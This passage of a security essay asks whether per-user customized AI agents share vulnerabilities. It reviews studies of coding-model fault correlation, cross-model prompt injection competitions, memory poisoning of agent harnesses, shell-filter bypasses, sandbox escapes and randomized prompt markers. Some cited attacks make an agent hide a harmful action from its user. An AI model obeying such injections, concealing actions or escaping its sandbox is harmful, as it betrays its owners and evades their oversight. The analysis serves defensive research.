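The specification was clear on this point but easy to get wrong. It was less clear about some conditions on angles. Programs from one Gemini model measured the angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but gives different answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The students who compared cosines had much the same problem forty years earlier.

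A user's request to a coding model is much less specific than this specification. The parent in the earlier example might ask an assistant to save attachments from the school without mentioning file names. Whether the program checks the names would then depend on the model. Looser requests could produce more varied programs, but they also make it easier for a model to omit the same precaution every time.

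### How many programs one input defeats

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs and found that 11,844 never gave a wrong majority answer. By our subtraction, the other 5,452 failed at least once.

Suppose that m of the 48 programs fail on the same inputs. A trio gets such an input wrong if it contains two or three of the m. The number of such trios is:

C(m, 2) × (48 − m) + C(m, 3)

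where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from m. For m = 17 this gives 4,896 trios, for m = 18 it gives 5,406, and for m = 19 it gives 5,928. Only 18 comes close to the published 5,452. The remaining 46 are exactly what one further pair of programs with its own shared fault would add, since that pair can join any of the 46 other programs. The same assumptions also reproduce the published average of 130.99 failures per trio, if the 18 share 419 failing inputs and the extra pair shares 10.

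One input would therefore defeat 18 of the 48 programs, a reach of f = 0.375. Only 21 programs had any observed fault, and 18 of them shared this one. If each infected agent had five contacts, as in the earlier worm example, it would pass a worm that relied on such a flaw to about 1.9 of them on average (5 × 0.375), so the worm would still spread.

Variety helped, since 30 of the 48 programs would have survived. If everyone had run the same program, picked at random from the 48, the average loss would have been the same, but there was a 37.5% chance that everyone's would have failed.

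The 0.375 also depends on which configurations the researchers chose. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed on any input, while the mistake appeared in 18 of the 37 programs from other tools. In a real population, the share of programs with the mistake would depend on how many people used each tool and model. Misjudging a circle in a missile program is also of no use to an attacker, so the figure shows how widely coding models can share a mistake but doesn't measure how widely NanoClaw forks share a vulnerability.

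Ron and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion, that N-version programming with coding models is useful. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. Voting clearly protects against an unusually bad program. But that one program caused 56% of all single-program failures, so the drop in the average overstates the improvement most users would notice. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. By the calculation above, trios drawn from them would average between 123 and 136 failures, or 21% to 29% fewer. On the 419 shared inputs, voting lowers the chance of a wrong answer only from 37.5% to 31%.

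### What varies between users

That experiment produced only one program per configuration, so it cannot show what happens when thousands of people ask the same model for the same thing. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages using three styles of prompt, with five attempts at each combination. One prompt just asked for a program, another told the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution.

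The researchers chose problems of medium difficulty, because they could learn little about diversity from programs that all succeed or all fail. They also discarded the 41% of solutions that failed three basic tests. For the rest, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance. The score is the difference divided by the standard deviation, so 0 would mean independence. For example, if two programs each fail three out of ten tests, chance gives an average overlap of 0.9 tests, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, their score is (3 − 0.9) / 0.7 = 3, the highest possible with ten tests.

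The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, which permits higher scores, but the share of program pairs with a statistically significant excess also rose, from 66% to 72%. This is bad for security because attackers often look for flaws in such inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much voting helped. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a group of three voting together 90% and a group of five 91%. The table shows the gain from voting as a share of what it would be if failures were independent, broken down by what the programs in a group had in common.

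| Programs in the group | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Share of the possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of model made the most difference and the prompt made almost none, even though one style of prompt explicitly asked for something unusual. In a population of per-user agents, mostly the prompts vary. NanoClaw directs its users to Claude Code, so most of its forks probably come from a few models by one company, with each owner wording the request differently.

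The three prompts asked for the same program in different ways, but owners of forks also ask for different features. The result therefore applies only to features that many owners want, such as reading mail or saving files. For those, it suggests that personal wording adds little protection.

Mixing models can also reduce reliability. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions. But even the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, solved 97% of problems, slightly fewer than GPT-OSS did alone. An owner who only wants a sound program is therefore better off with the strongest model, even if everyone else chooses it too. If everyone does, the flaw rate q falls across the population, but the remaining flaws are more likely to be shared.

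Programs that appeared to fail differently often had the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues manually inspected about 650 faulty solutions. In one problem, which was to find the connected values on a grid, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these solutions used overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the values' positions. A fixed exploit might work against only one of those patterns, but an attacker who understood the mistake could look for an input that works against each of the others.

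On other problems, programs failed on exactly the same inputs. One problem can be solved in the same time for any input, but many models wrote a loop that takes longer as the numbers get larger, so their programs timed out on the same tests. Four models produced 209 of the 254 solutions with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. In an agent that accepts messages from strangers, a loop like that could let an attacker tie up the program with one large number.

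Contest problems are short and precise, unlike an agent's harness. Nogueira and colleagues argue that such problems are a best case for independent failures, since real software adds ambiguity and shared dependencies. They did not test the largest models of the time, and newer models have since overtaken those used in both experiments. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but these results give little reason to expect two programs from the same model to make different mistakes. The stronger models in the study had less overlap with other models in where they failed, but their own solutions still tended to fail on the same inputs.

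### When an attacker chooses the input

All of these experiments used random inputs or a fixed set of tests, but an attacker can search for the input that does the most damage.

The circle mistake affected 419 inputs in a million, so a random tester would need about 2,400 attempts on average to find an affected input. A program with only that mistake has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. Someone who knows that coding models tend to confuse the two circles can immediately write down three points that trigger the mistake.

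In the example where half of all programs fail on 1% of inputs, a random input would defeat an average of 50 installations out of 10,000. An attacker who finds one of the hard inputs can send it to everyone and defeat 5,000. Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that intruders may exploit a hole intensively once somebody has found it. Averages over random inputs are therefore a poor guide to the damage from the worst one.

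Random tests can also miss a shared flaw. In the attachment example, a million file names made of random letters would probably never include one that points to a system folder. Two harnesses with that flaw would therefore pass every test, and the experiment would record no joint failures.

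## Flaws that different agents share

In the experiments with coding models, the programs shared little except their specification. Per-user agents share much more, because an owner who rewrites the harness still relies on components such as a language model, public software packages and the operating system's shell. Any component that stays the same when the harness code changes is a common layer. A flaw in a common layer can affect every installation that uses it, however much the owners' own code differs.

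Even an unlikely flaw in a common layer makes losses strongly correlated. Suppose each fork has an independent 10% chance of a flaw in its own code, and there is a 5% chance of a flaw in a layer that all forks use. Each fork then has at least one flaw with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. Any two forks are both flawed with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0595, compared with 0.145² ≈ 0.021 if they were independent. The correlation ρ is therefore (0.0595 − 0.021) / (0.145 × 0.855) ≈ 0.31. By the earlier rule, losses across the population vary about as much as they would with three groups of identical programs.

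### The layers of a customized agent

If the parent's school-mail assistant is a NanoClaw fork, it has roughly these layers:

| Layer | In the parent's assistant | Does customization change it? | What one flaw could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the school's mail and decides what to do | Only if the owner picks another model | Every agent on that model, and often agents on others |
| Vendor's agent kit | The coding agent that edits the fork, and any ready-made code that runs the model's tools | No | Every user of the affected feature |
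| Generated glue code | Puts school messages ahead of other mail | Yes | One fork, or more if the coding model repeats the mistake |
| Packages | The Telegram library | Partly, since owners choose different features | Every program with the affected version |
| Shell | Runs the agent's commands | No | Every harness that checks commands in the same faulty way |
| Container | Limits the agent to certain folders | The folders differ, but the mechanism doesn't | Every agent that relies on the same mechanism |
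| Credentials | The access token for the parent's mailbox | The token differs, but its powers may not | One account, unless the token opens others |

### Prompt injections that work on several models

Prompt injection exploits the model, and an owner can rewrite the whole harness without changing the model. Two forks that use the same model are therefore likely to be vulnerable to the same injections, and switching models gives only partial protection.

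The best evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

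The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on other weak models. Using a variety of models would therefore protect users of a strong model from attacks developed on a weak one, but it would do much less against an attacker who already had attacks that worked on the strongest.

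One group of 63 nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. In another contest, which the computing company Lambda ran with UC Berkeley, many of the 1,433 winning attacks shared forms that worked across applications. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a trick that gets a fake executive approval past an expenses agent and also makes a supply agent increase an order fiftyfold. Slightly different versions of the same message could therefore work against forks with different features.

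These figures probably overstate what a real attacker would achieve, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could adapt ideas that had worked on one model for use on another. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked on, at least half succeeded again, but not all. So even if everyone ran the same harness and model, a single message could have a reach f below 1.

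But an attacker can write a new message for each target. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained to write injections against one target. The attacking model also worked well against other leading models, including GPT-6 Luna, while a standard fixed injection scored at or near zero. A method can therefore work against many agents even if each injection it produces works against very few, and how widely the method works determines how much work an attacker has to do for each new victim.

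### The same attacks on different harnesses

That competition varied the model but not the harness. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied both. It used a model to generate attacks on personal agents, along with the files and web pages needed to carry them out, for less than $0.10 per successful attack. In 150 of its cases, the attacker tries to plant malicious instructions in something the agent keeps between sessions, such as its memory file or its collection of skills. The table shows the results for those cases when each harness ran Claude Sonnet 4.5.

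| Harness | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% |

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes Nanobot as a deliberately small Python program with a core loop of under 6,000 lines. Nanobot is not a fork of OpenClaw, and the two differ in code far more than two NanoClaw forks do, yet Nanobot was nearly as vulnerable. Averaged over four models, the attacks succeeded 65.7% of the time on OpenClaw and 64.2% on Nanobot. These averages don't show how often the same case worked on both, but because they add up to 129.9%, the overlap must have been at least 29.9% of all combinations of case and model.

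SeClaw and ZeroClaw, whose developers made security a priority, did much better, but SeClaw's protections also led it to complete far fewer tasks. ZeroClaw completed almost as many as OpenClaw in this test, but its protection depended on the model as well as the harness. When DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude, attacks on ZeroClaw succeeded 63.3% of the time.

Li and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much safer the other harnesses are. Nanobot's high rate is more significant because nobody selected the attacks to work on it.

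A study by the security company Lasso also found that the harness matters, although it varied the attacker's harness, not the victim's. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), five models each attacked simulated applications through two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source deepagents, making 100 attempts with each. The two harnesses had almost the same overall success rate. But Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times with deepagents and only once with the Claude Agent SDK, because the software that translated between Kimi and Anthropic's protocol usually ended the attack after one exchange. Kimi's attacks with deepagents averaged 14.3 exchanges.

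That result is mostly about compatibility, but another is more relevant to the case for diversity. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded about equally often with both harnesses, but was better at extracting hidden instructions with one and at producing harmful content with the other. Lasso's researchers attribute such shifts to where each harness places the attacker's objective among thousands of characters of its own instructions. A per-user harness could also arrange its instructions differently, and that might change which injections work on it. Claude Sonnet 5, however, performed almost identically with both harnesses.

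Neither study compared many forks of one program. A direct test would send the same injections to hundreds of customized NanoClaw installations that use the same model. The closest current effort may be a bug bounty by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition with 13 models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the bounty invites injections against agent harnesses already used in production.

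### One plugin flaw in four vendors' agents

A flaw in the coding agent that customizes a fork can expose the owner's machine whatever the fork looks like.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed such a flaw in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. Users of these agents can install plugins from marketplaces, which may pin a plugin, instructing the agent to install only the version somebody has reviewed. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, all four agents requested the pinned version but didn't verify that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute malicious code and take over the user's machine without any clicks from the user. AIR calls this a single design mistake that every major vendor made.

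Millions of agents shared the flaw, but a single attack would have reached only the users of the plugin whose repository the attacker controlled. It would still have hit owners of completely different forks. AIR has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected.

The flaw was in a shared layer, so one fix could protect many different forks. Trent (2026) reports in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, while Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Google withdrew support for Gemini CLI rather than fix it, and directed users to another product, Antigravity.

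The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in how seven coding agents handled configuration files for Git, which they all use. Researchers at the Black Hat security conference showed attacks on automated workflows that ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* notes that the three vendors had supplied similar default settings, so other organizations could have inherited the same weakness.

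### Generated code and the packages it adds

Customization changes the glue code, which connects the model to the owner's services. But different owners' coding models may make the same mistake, as happened with the circle calculation in the missile experiment. When the repeated mistake is a choice of package, attackers can exploit it directly because anyone can publish packages.

Tencent (2026), which sells a defense against this risk, warns that attackers can study which packages a model tends to add in particular situations, then exploit known flaws in those packages or publish poisoned versions. Agents that use the same model share these tendencies, even if their owners' requests all differ.

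Coding models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Spracklen and co-authors (2025) found that these invented names recur when researchers repeat the request. The repetition makes the names useful to attackers, who can publish malicious packages under them, an attack called slopsquatting. For example, if a model often invents the same plausible name for a package that reads school calendars, an attacker can register that name, and the next owner whose coding model invents it installs the attacker's code.

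If models choose packages that don't exist, forks with no private code in common could be vulnerable to the same attack, and I think per-user code is clearly at a disadvantage here. In a shared program, the maintainers choose the packages once, and if one doesn't exist, the installation fails for the first person who tries it. With per-user code, a model chooses them again for each owner, so an attacker gets a new chance every time.

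Real packages carry risk too. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an attack on Axios, a package downloaded about 100 million times a week. The attackers published two versions that brought in a malicious package. NanoClaw's Telegram skill pins its library to one version, so a newly compromised release wouldn't reach existing users automatically, but a flaw in the pinned version would affect all of them.

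### Ten of eleven agents with a weak command check

Many agents can run commands in the shell, the program that passes instructions from users and software to the operating system. The shell is the same for everyone, but each harness has its own way of preventing dangerous commands. If separate development produces different flaws, these safeguards should have different flaws.

In June 2026 the security company Adversa AI published a survey of eleven popular open-source agents. Adversa AI's *GuardFall* reports that ten of them left the boundary between agent and shell exploitable. For each one, the researchers read the code that was supposed to stop dangerous commands and tested it with commands that might get past it. Where they found a weakness, they ran the complete agent and gave it malicious content of the kind it might meet in a project's files. The ten agents fell into four groups:

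- Hermes, opencode and Goose compared the text of each command with a list of forbidden patterns. The shell interprets that text before running it, so the command that runs can differ from the one the agent checked.
- Cline and Roo-Code first split the command into parts, which caught more attacks but still missed some.
- Aider, Plandex and Open Interpreter had no automatic check by default. They relied on the user to approve commands, and each had a setting that removed this step.
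- OpenHands and SWE-agent ran commands in a disposable container, which protected the user's machine until somebody switched to a documented local mode.

The eleventh agent, Continue, interprets a command much as the shell would before deciding whether to allow it. None of 21 test commands got past this check without a request for the user's permission. But in Continue's automatic mode, which skips many of those requests, 18 of 24 malicious commands ran or would have run.

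The ten-out-of-eleven result doesn't mean one exploit has a reach of 0.91. An attacker whose command defeats the three text filters can't tell from that whether an OpenHands user has switched off the container. The attacks also needed the model to cooperate and, in most cases, a setting that let commands run without approval. Adversa AI used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for all the live tests, so the survey can't show how often other models would cooperate. The company sells AI security services and benefits from the publicity of a dramatic finding. But it named the agents, recorded which version of the code it tested and published its test cases, so others can check the results.

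Unlike two NanoClaw forks, these agents came from separate teams, but three of those teams chose the same weak method. They compared each command with a list, probably because that is the obvious way to block one. A coding model that gets the same request from thousands of owners might well choose it too. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's design in two days. In a common program, those two days of work would protect every user, while owners of forks would each have to know that they needed the change.

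### Containers and credentials

A container can limit the damage when the other layers fail, but NanoClaw's forks all rely on the same mechanism.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven ways to escape the restricted environments, or sandboxes, of four coding agents. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Eilon Cohen (not the Cohen who created NanoClaw), Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) explain that the agent usually wrote a file it had permission to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The agent rarely had to break the sandbox itself. For example, a code editor might read the project's settings and run a command it found there.

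These findings offer the diversity argument some support. Six of the seven escapes each affected only one product, so an attacker who had one would usually have needed another to attack a different product. The seventh used a background service on the user's computer that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach. The underlying mistakes were less varied, and Cohen and colleagues sort them into four kinds. Pillar has an interest in reporting such escapes because it sells a product that monitors for them, but the vendors fixed five of the seven, and Google accepted the other two as valid while judging them hard to exploit.

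Those were different products, however. Two NanoClaw forks that give the container access to the same kind of folder could both allow the same escape, and rewriting the message-routing code wouldn't prevent it.

Credentials such as passwords and access tokens differ between users. The token for the parent's mailbox doesn't open the neighbour's, whether they use a common program or a fork. But users share the habit of giving an agent more access than its task requires. Red Hat (2026) points out that plug-ins for Claude Code inherit all of the user's permissions, so a malicious change to a plug-in gets the full access of everyone who installs it afterwards. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets away from the agent entirely. For example, a harness can have a separate program add the mailbox token when the agent sends a request, so that an injection can't make the model reveal the token.

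### Which attacks per-user code could separate

An attack often needs several layers to fail, so a difference in any one of them can stop it. The fake school newsletter, for example, succeeds only if the model follows its instructions and the harness allows mail to strangers. If the message works on the model 60% of the time and 30% of owners allow such mail, the attack succeeds on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of installations. If the injection also spread by itself and each agent had five contacts, a compromised agent would infect 0.9 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. If every owner allowed mail to strangers, that average would be three.

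Per-user code can therefore help even when everyone uses the same vulnerable model, but only if it changes something the attack depends on. In this example, the attack depends on permission to email strangers, which a common program could also deny by default.

Per-user code is most likely to help against exploits of mistakes in the glue code, such as the unchecked attachment name, provided other forks don't repeat the mistake. It could also stop attacks that depend on exact details, such as where the agent keeps its memory file, from working across forks. OpenClaw and Nanobot keep theirs in different folders, so Li and colleagues needed an adapter, a short file that translates such details, to use the same attacks on both. An attacker would have to do similar work for each unfamiliar fork, unless they used the injection to tell the agent to find its own memory file.

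Changes to the glue code don't stop an injection that needs only the model and a permission most owners grant. They also don't protect against a poisoned package, a flaw in the owner's coding agent or an escape from the container.

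## Deliberate randomization and what it requires

Some attacks work only if the attacker knows an exact detail of the target, such as where a program keeps a certain function in memory. Per-user code may change such details by accident. In a moving-target defense, the defender changes them randomly and on purpose, so that what an attacker knows about them is wrong or goes out of date. Versions of Linux have done this since 2000, and researchers have measured how well it works, so it offers a standard for judging per-user code.

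The defense has five conditions:

1. The attack depends on the detail that changes.
2. The defender keeps the current value secret.
3. The value comes at random from a large set, so that guessing it takes a long time.
4. The defender can draw a new value if the old one leaks.
5. Legitimate use goes on as before.

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes deliberate randomization as using a secret key to select a transformation of the program. The transformation preserves the program's response to normal inputs but changes its response to a certain class of attacks. An attacker who learns the key can adapt the attack to the transformed program.

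### Random memory addresses

Suppose a server sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a line of text but copies in whatever a client sends, without checking the length. A longer line overwrites the memory that follows, including the return address, where the processor continues after dealing with the line. An attacker can run commands on the server by replacing that address with the address of `system`, a standard library function that runs any command it receives.

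Without address-space randomization, `system` has the same address on every machine with the same software, so one exploit works on all of them.

1. When the program starts, the operating system draws a random number for each large region of memory, such as the one that holds the libraries.
2. It moves the region by that amount and adjusts the program's own references to match.
3. Normal requests use the adjusted references, so legitimate users notice nothing.
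4. An exploit that contains the old address sends the processor to the wrong place, and the program usually crashes.

Every copy still has the flaw, so the flaw rate q doesn't change, but the reach f of a fixed exploit falls sharply. With 16 random bits there are 65,536 possible positions, so one exploit sent once to each of 10,000 vulnerable servers would compromise about 0.15 servers in total, on average.

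### How long guessing takes

An attacker who guesses wrong can try again, however. A secret with k random bits has 2^k possible values. If it stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs (2^k + 1)/2 tries on average, or about 2^(k−1). If the defender draws a new secret after every try, each guess has a 1 in 2^k chance, and the average is 2^k tries. For k = 16, that is about 32,768 tries with a fixed secret and 65,536 with a changing one. Changing the secret after every try therefore only doubles the attacker's work, as would adding one more random bit.

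*On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) tested this on the Apache web server, to which the researchers had added a flaw like the one above. The system shifted the libraries by an offset with 16 bits of randomness. On each try, the researchers guessed the address of `usleep`, which pauses a program. A wrong guess crashed the process, and Apache started another with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Because all the functions in the library had moved together, the address of `usleep` revealed the address of `system`.

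Over ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. The two machines shared a fast local network and Apache handled up to 150 connections at once, so an attack over the internet might take longer. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to allow at least 40 random bits. At the same speed, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years.

Guessing also causes thousands of crashes, which a monitoring program could detect. But if the monitor shut the server down, anyone could take the site offline by causing crashes. If it reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and still find a 16-bit secret in about two and a half days.

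### Guessing a long secret in pieces

Instruction-set randomization protects against attackers who send their own machine instructions for the processor to run. A secret key scrambles the program's instructions when the program loads, and the processor (or a program that imitates one) unscrambles each instruction just before running it. The attacker's instructions were never scrambled, so unscrambling turns them into nonsense.

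Guessing a whole 32-bit key would take about 2.1 billion tries on average. *Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) showed that an attacker could instead guess it one byte at a time. The instruction that returns from a function is a single byte, so it has only 256 possible scrambled forms, and the attacker can try each in turn. A wrong form usually crashes the process, while the right one lets the server run long enough to answer, which reveals that byte of the key. Finding all four bytes therefore takes at most 1,024 tries, plus a few to rule out false alarms.

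Few flaws let a server answer before it crashes, so Sovarel and colleagues also tried a two-byte instruction that jumps back to itself. A correct guess leaves the server in an endless loop with the connection open. This method needs at most 66,048 tries for a 32-bit key. Some systems use a much longer key, but the researchers designed a worm that needed only 100 bytes of it, and they could find enough of the key in about six minutes.

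The attack works only if the server keeps the same key after each crash. A new key makes the attacker start again, so frequent changes help much more here than against guesses at the whole secret. Evans and colleagues modeled an attacker who has to find four key bytes in order. Their model implies the following averages:

| Defender changes the key | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|
| Never | about 514 |
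| After every 100 tries | about 110,000 |
| After every 25 tries | about 8.5 million |
| After every 4 tries | about 17 billion |

They thought changes after every 50 or 100 tries were ineffective. More frequent changes are feasible for some programs, since one implementation drew new keys every tenth of a second and slowed the program by 14% on average.

### Leaks and attacks that avoid the secret

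A program may leak its secret. For example, a common C function for copying text leaves out the end marker when the text fills the available space. If a server later sends that text to a client, it also sends whatever follows in memory, which may include addresses. One such leak can replace all 32,768 guesses, and it can defeat a 40-bit secret too. Drawing a new secret helps only if it happens before the attacker uses the leaked one, and the attacker may need as few as two network exchanges.

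Attackers can also make each guess cover more possibilities. If they don't know where their own code will be in memory, they can put 127 do-nothing instructions in front of it, so that a jump to any of 128 places works. This removes up to 7 bits of randomness. If all 7 are removed, a 16-bit secret has only 512 distinguishable values, and guessing it takes about 256 tries on average.

Evans and colleagues sorted attacks by how much it helps to keep changing the secret:

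| Attack | How it works | Benefit of changing the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | It depends on nothing the defense randomizes | None |
| Deputy | It gets the program to apply the secret for the attacker | None |
| Guessing | It tries possible values of the whole secret | At most doubles the attacker's time |
| Probing | It gets the program to reveal the secret | Some, if changes are very frequent |
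| Incremental | It finds the secret one piece at a time | Possibly large |

Prompt injection bypasses both address-space and instruction-set randomization, because the attacker's text reaches the model through the agent's normal work. Attackers can also easily get an agent to act for them. Suppose each harness gives its memory file a random name. An attacker who injects the instruction "remember this" doesn't need the name, because the harness already has it.

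### Variants that no single input can defeat

*N-Variant Systems* (Cox, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes a defense that needs no secret, so an attacker cannot defeat it by learning one. It runs two or more variants of a server and sends every request to all of them. The variants behave identically on normal requests, but their designers build them so that any input of a certain kind that takes over one variant causes a visible failure in another.

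For example, one variant might use only memory addresses that begin with 0, and the other only addresses that begin with 1. An exploit that contains the exact address of `system` can be right for at most one variant. The other variant tries to use an invalid address, and a monitor detects this before the server sends any output. The monitor then restarts both variants, so at worst the attack interrupts the service. Even an attacker who knows the whole design can't write an exploit of this kind that works on both variants.

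N-version programming offers no such guarantee, since separately written programs can share mistakes, as they did in the missile experiments. Cox and colleagues raise a similar objection to running two existing web servers, such as Apache and Microsoft's IIS, side by side, because the protection depends on whether the two happen to respond differently to an attack. They concede that such a pair might catch attacks on the application's logic that their own variants would miss.

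The guarantee covers only the property that the designers vary. A malicious file name or an injected instruction would work the same way in both variants. The variants must also behave identically when they are not under attack. That would be difficult for complete agents, since a model often gives different answers to the same message, and the monitor might mistake the difference for an attack.

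Per-user forks lack both this protection and majority voting because each fork processes only its owner's input. Even if the parent's fork and the neighbour's have different flaws, an attacker with an exploit for each can take over both.

### Random markers in an agent's prompt

Researchers have also tried randomizing details that prompt injection depends on. A harness can put separators around external text and tell the model to ignore any instructions between them. If the separators are always curly brackets, an attacker can include a closing bracket so that the text after it appears to be outside the marked area. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025) instead chose a separator pair at random from a list of 84 for each request.

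They calculate the chance that an attack succeeds when the attacker knows the whole list:

P = 1/n + (n − 1)/n × r

Here n is the number of separator pairs and r is the chance that the attack works even after a wrong guess. With n = 100 and r = 5%, P is 5.95%. A million pairs would reduce it only to about 5%, because the remaining successful attacks don't depend on guessing the separator.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 attack texts five times each on an agent that summarized text. The attacks succeeded 1.83% of the time with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3.3. Role-playing attacks, which ask the model to adopt a persona without ethical limits, succeeded 33.4% of the time on Llama. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, five wordings of the harness's instructions, all with the same list of separators, gave attack success rates from 21% to 95%.

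A list of 84 pairs provides only 6.4 bits of randomness, and this one is public. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced it with markers generated afresh for each request, each containing a 96-bit code. They compared the two methods on the same attacks:

| Attack and model | Success with a pair from the list | Success with fresh markers |
|---|---|---|
| Altered spelling with an urgent tone, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
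| Instruction split into parts, Llama 3.3 | 87% | 13% |
| Altered spelling with an urgent tone, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 38% |

The difference on DeepSeek could be due to chance. Secrecy may not explain the large gains on Llama. The attacks were fixed texts, and the model didn't reveal a separator in any of these runs. The new markers were also long and labelled "BEGIN" and "END", and Wang and colleagues had found that long, labelled separators work better. A fixed marker of the same form might have done nearly as well against these attacks.

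The markers are also hard to keep secret, because the model has to read them. In attacks that requested the markers, the model repeated them every time under both methods. Using new markers for each request limits the damage, since a leaked one is useless for the next request.

*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) describes randomized prompt structure as effective against attacks that exploit a predictable layout. But attackers who adapt may not need to know the layout. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. By repeatedly revising their attacks based on the results, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Against Spotlighting, a defense that marks text with special delimiters,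 standard attacks succeeded about 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95%.

Spotlighting differs from a fresh secret marker for each request, so results on it don't directly measure the newer method. But Nasr and colleagues found that the same types of attack worked with and without the prompt-based defenses. Those attacks apparently didn't rely on breaking the delimiters, so keeping the delimiters secret probably wouldn't have stopped them.

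### Random marks in tool names

An attacker can also offer the agent a malicious tool with a misleading description. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) tested two defenses that alter tool names, using four small models. The first, which disguises the names, cut the success rate of one such attack on Qwen3 8B from about 74% to 35%. That attack had almost never worked on the other three models. A simpler attack of the same type still succeeded 94% of the time on Qwen, almost the same rate as without the disguise. The disguise made this simpler attack less successful on one other model but more successful on the remaining two, where its success rate rose from about 23% to 38% and from 12% to 28%.

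The disguise also interfered with legitimate use. Without any attack, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 66% to 48%.

The second defense added a mark to each genuine tool's name, calculated from a secret key. Qwen still chose the malicious tool 63% of the time in the first attack. But the harness checked the mark before running any tool and caught every malicious call, because an attacker without the key couldn't produce a valid mark. The smallest model often copied the marks incorrectly, so even with no attack, the check raised false alarms on half of its calls.

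Here ordinary code checks the secret, so the attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to choose the wrong tool. But the check wouldn't stop the fake school newsletter, since that attack misuses the agent's real email tool.

### Coding agents that vary code on purpose

Address-space randomization can be automatic because it doesn't change what a program is supposed to do. Evans and colleagues also considered changes to a program's higher-level behaviour, which could disrupt a wider range of attacks. The obstacles they saw were that people had to write the variants by hand and that nobody could easily work out how much security the differences provided.

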